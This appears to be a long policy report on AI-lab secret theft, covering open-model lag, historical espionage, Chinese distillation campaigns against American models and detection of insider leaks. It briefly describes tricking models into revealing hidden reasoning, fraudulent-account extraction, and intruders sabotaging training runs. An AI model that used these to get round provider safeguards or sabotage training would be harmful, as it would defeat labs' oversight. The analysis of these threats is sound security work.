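A leader can lose its visible advantage on a task where performance has an upper limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method now helps mainly those who haven't reached that level. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any score with an upper limit, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may persist. A narrow gap on benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that the leader's methods or chips no longer matter.

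### The lag of open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide the most direct measure of how far behind the followers are. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI compares them with the best closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the leading open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured a gap of three months and 7 points.

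The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries, because some open models are American and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. They also exclude models that a lab uses internally but has not released.

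At the rate used earlier, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a four-month lag equals a gap of about 2.5 times and a seven-month lag a gap of about five times. If the followers had as many chips as the leaders, the whole gap would be due to methods. If they had fewer, methods would account for less of it, and the followers' methods might even be more efficient by this measure. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and Epoch AI gives it 148 points against GPT-5's 150, with an uncertainty of several points on each score. Epoch AI also estimates that K2.5 used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

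K2.5's result is hard to reconcile with a secret American advantage of 10 to 100 times, unless much of the secret had already leaked. Moonshot could also have benefited from distillation, which gives a model some of the benefit of another company's compute without counting that compute in the model's training total. The lag alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

If the leaders' methods improve threefold a year and a rival's methods stay four months behind, the leaders are always about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival (the cube root of three). Benchmark scores would look the same whether the rival was finding the same methods on its own four months later or getting all of them from a spy with a four-month delay.

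If the labs stopped every leak, a rival that relied on its own research would carry on as before, but one that relied on a spy could fall further behind. If the second rival could improve its methods only twofold a year without the spy, the leaders would be about 2.2 times as efficient as that rival after a year and 3.2 times after two. A short lag therefore cannot show that theft is unimportant, because it would be expected both if the leaders had few secrets and if they had many secrets and poor security.

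### A range for *m*

For an established Chinese lab that obtained everything a leading American lab knew about training, this evidence is consistent with an *m* between about 1 and 10, and values from 2 to 5 seem most plausible. Most of the company comparisons with DeepSeek fall in that range, and the measured lags suggest similar or lower values. A value near 1 can't be ruled out because of Kimi K2.5 and Google's small or absent advantage in some comparisons. By the earlier formula, an *m* of 2 to 5 corresponds to a gain of roughly three to seven months if the Chinese lab's compute grows fivefold a year, or eight to 18 months if it has to rely on better methods alone.

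The upper end of the range allows for a breakthrough that only one lab has. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also made the models more expensive to use. A rival that stole such a method before other labs had it could briefly gain about that much. Stealing a few ordinary methods once would yield less than the range suggests, while a newcomer with weak methods of its own could gain more if it had enough chips and skilled staff.

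Aschenbrenner's lower figure of 10 is at the edge of this range, and the measurements so far allow 100 for an established lab only because their error margins are wide. These results don't refute him, because he was describing the advantage American labs could have if they kept their secrets, and he expected that they wouldn't. If he was right about the leaks, the measured gap would be small because rivals already had most of what was worth stealing.

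The range is a judgement based on several weak measurements, some of which depend on the same guesses about how much compute closed labs use. The company comparisons end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about recent advances in reinforcement learning, where a lab's most valuable secrets might now be. The lag includes newer models but combines the effects of chips, methods, distillation and possible theft. A better estimate would require the labs' own records of how much each method helped, which the labs are also trying to protect.

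## How much of a rival's pace comes from theft

An established Chinese lab that stole everything a leading American lab knew about training might gain three to seven months if its compute kept growing. Nobody has measured how much Chinese labs have actually gained from theft. Researchers have estimated the gains from theft in two older cases, the Soviet atomic bomb and East German industry, where they could eventually consult the thief's own records.

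### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Soviet spies had penetrated Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, and several other sites, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. He told the Soviets how to detonate a bomb by implosion, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze the nuclear material, and gave them a sketch of the American bomb with important dimensions. The historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

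In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years (reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates that all the Western scientists who passed on secrets saved them about two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a later estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

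The estimates differ partly because they cover different spies and partly because each depends on a guess about what Soviet scientists would have achieved without espionage. A RAND report described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* argued that Soviet scientists were far from starting from scratch in 1945, which would limit how much time Fuchs could have saved them.

How much time theft saves also depends on what was holding the project up. The Soviets obtained a large amount of uranium around the end of the war, and by their own account this saved them at least a year. Getting a bomb design sooner does not bring the test forward if the country is still waiting for its nuclear material. For the same reason, nobody can simply add the year saved by the uranium to the years saved by the spies.

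People who worked on the Soviet atomic bomb also disagreed about how much espionage had helped. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the bomb's success. The scientists were incensed and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said it left many questions they had to answer themselves. A stolen log of failed training runs would help an AI lab in much the same way, by showing it which approaches to avoid.

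In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. A history published by the CIA lists espionage as one of four things its analysts failed to allow for, along with information made public after the war, the help of German scientists, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

If spying saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, it would otherwise have been about 4.6 to 6.1 years behind the United States instead of 4.1. Its spies would therefore have closed between a ninth and a third of the gap.

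### East German industrial espionage

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the most careful measurement of what espionage is worth, uses a database kept by the Stasi, the East German security service. The database lists nearly 190,000 pieces of technical information that Stasi informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords of each.

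*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson, tests whether East German industries that received more stolen information in one three-year period closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany in the next. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to assign 151,627 items of stolen information to 16 industries. For each industry in East and West Germany, they then calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Their test allowed for patents, the size of the gap at the start and lasting differences between industries.

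East German industries that received more intelligence from spies caught up with West Germany faster. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. By that estimate, spying kept East German productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been, a gain worth roughly €10 billion a year according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

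Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had simply sent spies into industries where East Germany was going to catch up anyway. They looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect of stolen information was more than twice as large by this method, although the difference was within the margin of error. They also checked 18 other countries that received none of the information and found almost no link between East German spying and faster growth there.

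Even so, the effect of spying was modest compared with the productivity gap between West and East Germany. In the working paper, West German productivity was 2.9 times East Germany's in 1989. Applying the published estimate to that figure gives a ratio of about 3.3 without spying. Two decades of systematic theft therefore closed about an eighth of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and only 2.8 per cent of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity. But the grades were an imperfect guide, because low-graded items also seemed to help, while middle-graded ones had no clear effect.

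Industries already close to the West German level gained most. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the same amount of information had about six times the effect it had in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, Glitz and Meyersson could not detect a reliable effect. They suggest that engineers close to the frontier could make better use of what the spies sent. The Soviet Union had similar difficulties, and its stolen technology often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

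Theft also weakened the thief's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, and in the working paper's simulation this loss offset about a quarter of the direct benefit. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole programme a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and the state spent more and more on stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that research suffered but find that the economy still gained overall.

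A country can steal a great deal and still fall behind, as East Germany did in electronics. About two-thirds of the stolen items concerned this industry, but West German electronics went from 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage.

### What carries over to AI

Chinese AI labs resemble the East German industries that gained most from spying, because they are near the frontier and employ people who can use what they obtain. Chip controls also give them a similar motive by making efficient methods more valuable. East Germany relied more on spying as the West tightened its embargo on advanced technology.

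East German companies could also tell the spies what they needed. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several sources delivered parts of the technology. A thief who knows what is needed is more likely to find the few items that matter. There is no public evidence that any Chinese AI lab has made such a request.

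Unlike a stolen bomb design, which keeps working, a stolen AI method loses value as methods improve. Theft may also discourage research less in AI than it did in bomb development, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and any that neglected its own research would risk losing to another.

East Germany was also easier to study. Trade, foreign investment and migration brought it little Western technology, so Glitz and Meyersson could attribute changes to espionage with some confidence. A Chinese lab can learn from American ones in many ways besides theft.

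In both older cases, spying closed between a ninth and a third of the gap that would otherwise have existed. If theft had helped Chinese AI as much, the four-month lag of open models would be four and a half to six months without it. These figures only illustrate scale, since Chinese labs may have obtained nothing as useful as Fuchs's sketch, or they may have a better-placed source than the Soviets had.

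### What else could explain China's progress

The simplest explanation for Chinese labs' pace is good research. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators in April 2026 that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft. DeepSeek's own contributions to its V3 model and Moonshot's fix for unstable training support her view.

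Chinese researchers can also read American papers and study American models. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models. Nvidia has also published the training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models, according to Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Toner says that researchers frequently take algorithmic secrets with them when they move between companies and countries. When an engineer returns to China, outsiders can see the move, but they can't tell whether the engineer's skill or a former employer's secrets helped the new employer.

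Some labs may have more chips than they admit. In February 2026, a senior US official said the government believed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which were then Nvidia's fastest and subject to export restrictions. No court has tested this claim. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, reports the claim and adds that Chinese labs have rented American chips through cloud services in other countries and physically carried training data to clusters in Southeast Asia.

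Training data can leak separately from methods. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner mentions the breach in her testimony but does not say who the hackers were or whether a Chinese lab received the data.

| Possible cause | What a Chinese lab gains | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research | New methods | Papers and released code |
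| Published papers and open models | Methods, weights and sometimes data | Citations and similar designs |
| Returning or newly hired staff | Skill, and possibly secrets | Job changes, but not what people remember |
| Smuggled or offshore chips | More compute | Some shipments, court cases and official claims |
| Distillation | Training data and graded answers | Suspicious use of American models |
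| Stolen know-how | Methods, settings and records of failure | Usually nothing |

Stolen know-how is harder for outsiders to observe than any other cause of a rival's pace. Distillation leaves records on American companies' servers, which is one reason it dominates the public debate.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation gives a lab the products of another lab's know-how. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes four ways in which a Chinese lab can use an American model:

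- It can ask the model to write examples and tasks, and train its own model on them.
- It can collect the model's step-by-step reasoning. American labs usually hide this, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.
- It can have the model find duplicates, errors and poor material in existing training data.
- It can use the model as a grader. In reinforcement learning, its own model tries to solve a problem and the American one judges the result.

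All four save work, and the American company's chips do part of the computation. But a developer can't learn from any of them how the American lab designed its model, chose its settings or kept thousands of chips working together. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain stages but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Moonshot, for example, could not have found out why its attention scores were growing out of control by questioning an American chatbot.

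Distilled data also has to be renewed, unlike a stolen method. A lab that needs more must go back to the American model, and the American company may have blocked its accounts by then.

Imitation has a further weakness in long tasks. Taboga explains that a student model learns from situations the teacher reached, but its own mistakes take it into situations the teacher never showed it. If *ε* is the chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, then

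chance of at least one departure in *T* steps = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If a student model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of departing from what its teacher would do, it will depart at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in recovering from its own errors, which copying good answers alone does not provide.

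This objection does not apply to the last use on the list, because when an American model grades a Chinese model's attempts, the Chinese model learns from its own mistakes. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude this way. Grading could pass on some of the ability that simple copying misses, although the Chinese lab still needs its own system for running the training.

### The size of the campaigns

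In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and roughly 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves few for DeepSeek. OpenAI has told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' outputs, and Google has reported attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning.

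Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, as cited by CNAS, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is only 1 to 3 per cent of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, but 23 to 63 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. Distillation on this scale could therefore supply much of a model's post-training data but very little of its pretraining data. The true volume may be higher, because these figures cover only campaigns that companies detected and disclosed.

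CNAS argues that the companies would be making a remarkable strategic error if all this effort brought them nothing. That is reasonable, but the effort may have been cheap. Taboga lists a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, so even 400 billion tokens would cost the three companies $10 million in total. MiniMax alone reported spending $141 million on compute for research. A company could rationally spend its share of the $10 million for a fairly small improvement.

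CNAS has other evidence that distillation is common and useful. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. China also has relatively few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its labs may get such data from American models instead. Epoch AI found that distillation improved models' scores on particular tests. None of this evidence measures how much slower Chinese labs would be without distillation.

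The accusations remain unproven in court. Anthropic said Moonshot's queries concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step tasks, and Moonshot later reported its best Kimi K3 results in the same areas. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that data from those queries went into K3. The match is suggestive, but customers also pay for these skills, so Moonshot would have had reason to work hard on them anyway.

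### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The US government made a much stronger claim in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. According to CNN, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They based this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which used a grey market of intermediaries to get around American companies' restrictions.

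A Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington said the United States was hyping distillation in a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, who had credited that progress to self-reliance, called for more cooperation between the two countries.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions against companies whose distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft". The October sanctions over the files Linwei Ding took are separate.

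Toner, by contrast, testified that distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies can follow American labs so quickly. She accepted that there is strong evidence of distillation by these companies and that it helps them, but said several other factors, some lawful and some not, matter at least as much. She also told the senators that public information does not show how significant distillation's role is.

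Toner spoke more than four months before the advisory, so she was not responding to it, and the agencies may have unpublished evidence. But the size and sophistication of a campaign indicate how much a company wanted the data and don't measure how much it gained. The token estimates suggest a middle position, in which distillation could be central to how some Chinese labs teach their models to reason and write code, while the labs' own methods, engineers and chips account for most of what happens before that stage. On the public evidence, Toner's position is easier to defend because it claims less.

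### Why nobody can divide up the credit

To measure what distillation contributed to a Chinese model, researchers would have to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that they would need the original model, the company's private training data and all the distilled data, none of which is available to them. A full-scale test would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

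Comparing finished models is easier, but the results are ambiguous. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles. This pattern is consistent with distillation, because science and coding may be easier to extract, but also with Chinese labs spending their limited resources on the skills with the most commercial value.

A low training cost is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one while reportedly using a tenth of the compute. The Chinese lab may have methods that are ten times as efficient, which it could have invented, read about or stolen. It may also have used distilled data or undeclared chips. If its true compute was three times the reported figure, its methods would need to be only about 3.3 times as efficient.

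The causes also reinforce one another. Suppose a lab's own research alone would double its effective compute and distilled data alone would raise it by half. Together they might quadruple it, because a stronger model can learn more from the same examples. Distillation then contributes a factor of 2 if it is counted after the research, but 1.5 if it is counted first. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, those factors equal 3.1 and 1.8 months of growth. Both answers are correct, so even complete information would not produce a single figure for distillation's share.

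Stolen know-how would interact with the other causes in the same way. A secret reinforcement learning method might be worth little to a lab with poor training data but a great deal to one that had just collected millions of answers from Claude.

### Evidence that would help

Researchers could begin by training smaller open models with and without distilled data. CNAS recommends this, along with studying what Chinese developers say to one another and mapping the intermediaries that sell access to American models. The experiments could build on Nvidia's published data and recipes. They would show how much distillation can help, but not how much it helped a particular Chinese lab.

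American companies already have some of the records needed for a test like Glitz and Meyersson's test of informants who stopped reporting. They know when they banned a group of accounts or began hiding a model's reasoning. If the Chinese lab that depended on those accounts then improved more slowly than its competitors, reduced distillation would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because labs replace banned accounts within hours and can distil one another's models.

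A reliable count of the chips used in Chinese training runs would show how much of a model's performance the hardware could explain, leaving less to attribute to better methods, distilled data and theft.

Investigators would need dated records from inside the Chinese lab to separate theft from independent discovery. Those records would normally show failed tests and gradual improvements if the team found a method by itself. A team that received the method might start with settings close to the final ones, but a published paper or a new colleague could have the same effect. The Stasi's files became available only after the East German state had collapsed, and Soviet scientists published their records more than 40 years after their first bomb. A court case might bring some evidence out sooner, although Ding's trial left open whether anyone had used the files he took.

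## Why a lab may not notice that it has been copied

A lab whose training method has been copied still has its code, documents and models, and its next training run goes as well as it otherwise would, unless the thief also tampers with it. The lab loses part of its lead when another company uses the method, but this happens inside that company, perhaps months later. The lab can learn of the theft only from traces of how someone reached the information, or from changes in a rival's work.

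### Traces inside the lab

Labs can log who opened which file and when, but this helps little against an insider, because reading about the lab's methods is part of the job. If 1,000 people have broad access, as Dean assumed for the leading company in 2024, a leaker's entries look like everyone else's. The log also can't show whether an employee later described a document to a friend. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that researchers at frontier labs generally believe some single insights could make a rival's training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government.

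Some methods of theft bypass the systems that a lab logs. Prosecutors allege that Russian handlers told a man named Igor D'iu to sit in a coffee shop near a Palo Alto defence technology company and photograph employees' laptop screens (Los Angeles Times, *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say*, 2026). The company was not an AI lab, but AI researchers also work in cafés. Mint reports that OpenAI tells its staff to use screen protectors on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners to spy.

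The recording device in OpenAI's conference room would not have appeared in a file log either. OpenAI found it about two days after someone installed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The company said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations in the room, where prosecutors say meetings often dealt with confidential research.

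Large unusual uploads are easier to spot than small ones, yet Google took about a year and a half to notice Linwei Ding's. Dean guesses that the most useful secrets might fit on a few pages, which an employee could retype at home without triggering an alarm set to detect terabytes of weights.

When an employee resigns, the lab at least knows when to look for theft, and Ding downloaded his files less than two weeks before he left. But AI researchers change jobs often, and most have stolen nothing. A spy who supplies a steady leak also has good reason to stay. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told Mint that employers traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust what that person does. This approach misses anyone who starts leaking years after being hired.

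Identity checks can fail. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Such an operative looks like any other remote worker to the employer.

### Traces in a rival's work

A company that steals a method can leave it out of what it publishes. If a rival publishes a method that a lab had kept secret, the lab still has to work out where the rival got it. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model described three techniques that Harris and Harris call "exactly the kinds of advantages" that American labs develop internally. An American lab that had already found one of them privately would have learned from the report that DeepSeek had it too, but not how DeepSeek got it.

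Engineers can also test a rival's model, and its answers, response times and benchmark results may reveal part of its architecture, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. If the rival releases the weights, anyone can examine the architecture directly. But these methods reveal little about how the rival trained the model, and stolen engineering know-how can make a run cheaper without changing the model.

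A lab might instead look for a sudden jump in the rival's pace. If the rival's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a stolen method with a compute multiplier of 1.5 would move it ahead by about 1.8 months. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, four months corresponds to 8 points, so the theft would add fewer than 4 points to the rival's score. The scores are uncertain by several points, so nobody could detect the gain.

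### "We haven't seen a similar model"

The Harris brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an AI lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no models resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The brothers were perplexed that leading labs expected thieves to show off what they had stolen.

The official spoke to an AI worker, an insider described that conversation to Gladstone, and Edouard Harris repeated it to the newspaper's reporter without naming the lab. The brothers investigated in coordination with the State Department, which said their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The story is therefore weak evidence about how people at labs generally think, but the official's reasoning can be checked without knowing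 who the official was.

Suppose the official starts with a 30 per cent probability that someone in China has stolen the lab's methods. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no similar Chinese model is 80 per cent if there was a theft and 95 per cent if there wasn't. These numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of theft after seeing no such model is

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 27%

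The official should be only slightly less worried than before. The result depends mainly on how likely a thief is to reveal the theft by releasing a similar model. The next table changes that likelihood and keeps the other two assumptions the same.

| Chance of seeing no similar model after a theft | Probability of theft after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |

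The official's confidence would make sense only if a thief almost always released something recognisable soon after the theft. A rival that obtained a method last month has not had time to adapt it, train a model and release it, so the absence of a similar model is not evidence against a theft that recent.

### Why a thief may show nothing

A rival can use a stolen method for its own research and keep the resulting model private. It can also wait until other companies find or publish the same idea, which often happens within months, and then use the method openly without attracting attention.

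A careful thief would also mix stolen ideas with original work. The rival's engineers would have to write new code for their own chips anyway, and they could run the experiments that normally lead to such a discovery. By Barnett's estimates, the published experiments behind several major innovations would now cost less than $1,500 to repeat. For ideas like these, a company could produce a convincing research record for very little money, and its claim of independent discovery would be hard to disprove.

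Governments may also want to hide their progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a country racing to build very advanced AI has reason to understate its progress, because rivals might sabotage its work if they knew how far it had come. He also notes that outsiders watch chips and data centres, though a new algorithm can matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although DeepSeek was not hiding it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), research itself needs relatively few chips and leaves little else for outsiders to see.

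Chinese labs compete for customers and many of them release their weights, so a company that hid its best model for long would lose business. But it can sell a strong model without revealing how it learned to train one, so a thief can hide the origin of a method much more easily than its results.

### What Gladstone reported in 2025

In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all American frontier labs. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the sources are anonymous and the published version hides many details, so outsiders can check little of it.

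They found that labs hired through social networks, with little or no regard for national security. This finding rests partly on their own experience as independent researchers, when they were receiving news of companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020. A former senior intelligence official also told them of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. If that is right, copies of a lab's work can circulate among many people abroad without the public hearing of it.

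A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company. The first could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model. The second, by his assessment, would have let any employee move weights off the company's servers undetected. He said that security teams and managers knew about the flaws but left them unaddressed for months, and he did not know whether they had since been fixed. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the claims "appear outdated". The researcher's account doesn't show that anyone used the flaws, but if he is right, a log with no sign of theft might have been weak evidence that no weights were taken.

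Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already used hacking to get access to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. This makes successful theft from AI labs more plausible, though it isn't evidence of any particular case.

Harris and Harris advise Americans to assume that the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. They add that they have no specific information about which companies received them. The assumption is defensible for planning security, because a lab that wrongly thinks its secrets are safe may go on leaking them for years. But it is a poor estimate of what has happened. Theft may leave no traces, but there would also be none if nothing had been stolen, so their absence is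 not evidence that everything has leaked.

### How a lab could improve its chances

A lab can mark its documents so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. It might write a memo with ten places where either of two wordings would do, and give each reader a different combination. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough for 1,000 employees. The method works only if the lab later sees the leaked text, and a thief who summarises the memo removes the marks. A false technical detail, such as an invented failed experiment, might survive a summary and turn up in a rival's work, but it could also mislead the lab's own engineers.

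Access records are more useful when fewer people need each document. If 12 people are authorized to open a file, investigators have 12 people to interview after a leak, and access by anyone else stands out in the log. Keeping records for years also lets investigators check past access after a tip, even if nothing looked suspicious at the time.

A lab may have to learn from a government that it has been copied, since intelligence agencies can sometimes see inside a foreign company and a lab can't legally do so. Harris and Harris say that labs receive no regular updates on the threats they face, and they recommend that the US government provide these updates and declassify useful information quickly. Information also doesn't flow easily from labs to the government. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to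 the government.

A public warning is less useful to a lab than a specific tip, because it gives the lab reason to be careful without identifying which document has leaked. In November 2026, for example, US intelligence warned that China was mobilising its government, private companies and citizens to steal AI and chip technology through hacking and seduction, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

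Labs could also share reports of suspicious contacts. OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a friendly stranger at a playground, there with a child, turns out to be a spy. One such conversation looks harmless, but if employees of three labs had met the same stranger, the pattern would be obvious to anyone who saw all three reports. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a centre, set up by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share this kind of information. The US government's AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but for the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

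### Seeing theft in every discovery

The security official's reasoning also fails in reverse, because the appearance of a similar Chinese model may be only weak evidence of theft. In the same illustrative example, such a model has a 20 per cent chance of appearing after a theft and a 5 per cent chance without one, so its appearance would raise the probability of theft from 30 to about 63 per cent. But the 5 per cent assumes that Chinese labs could rarely build such a model alone, and they are now only months behind. If the chances were instead 95 per cent with theft and 85 per cent without, a similar model would raise the probability of theft only to about 32 per cent.

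Searching for suspicious employees can also produce mostly false alarms. If a lab of 1,000 people had five leakers, Dean's assumption for 2024, a monitoring system that flags 80 per cent of leakers and 2 per cent of everyone else would flag four leakers and about 20 innocent people. With only one leaker, at best about one in 21 flagged people would be guilty.

Much of that suspicion would probably fall on Chinese staff. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that many employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers want much stricter vetting, but they also call Chinese researchers invaluable to American technology. A lab that drove them away over false alarms would lose their skills, and some might take what they know to a competitor.

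A false alarm between governments could be more dangerous. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. If they responded with sabotage, China might retaliate.

Despite their warnings, Harris and Harris describe Chinese labs as genuine contenders "even absent espionage". An American lab that attributed all of its rivals' progress to theft would expect them to fall behind once it stopped the leaks. But rivals that had been finding the methods themselves would keep pace anyway.

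## When a lab's own training runs look buggy

Copying a lab's know-how does not make its training runs fail, so a run that crashes or trains badly needs some other explanation. A lab can still suffer a theft and a series of faulty runs in the same months, and there are three ways this could happen:

- An intruder with access to the training systems also tampers with them, by making a hidden change to code, data or hardware so that a run fails or performs worse.
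- The intrusion disturbs the systems by accident. Spying software uses memory and network capacity, and it can crash a program that it was only meant to watch.
- The faults are ordinary and have nothing to do with the theft, but they keep the engineers busy and give managers a ready explanation for a shrinking lead.

Accidental disturbance is probably the least common of these, because a competent spy tries to prevent it. The third can occur without a saboteur, and every large run has faults.

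### Faults that every large run has

Engineers notice an interruption at once because training stops, which happens every few hours on the largest clusters. Faults that don't stop the run are harder to recognise. The training error may jump, which is called a loss spike, or the model may learn more slowly than expected.

Silent data corruption, meaning unreported chip errors, can cause either. Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures, which cover only the events the companies recognised.

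Ma and colleagues did the first detailed study of how real faults of this kind affect language model training. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, using software that fixes the order of every calculation. With that software, two healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference had to come from the fault.

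The faulty machines calculated correctly most of the time. One did so for about 450 training steps before its model began to drift from the model trained on the healthy machine. In the worst case, the error in a single step's correction to the weights was 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct value. The weights moved steadily apart, but the training loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to that on the healthy one, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the fault.

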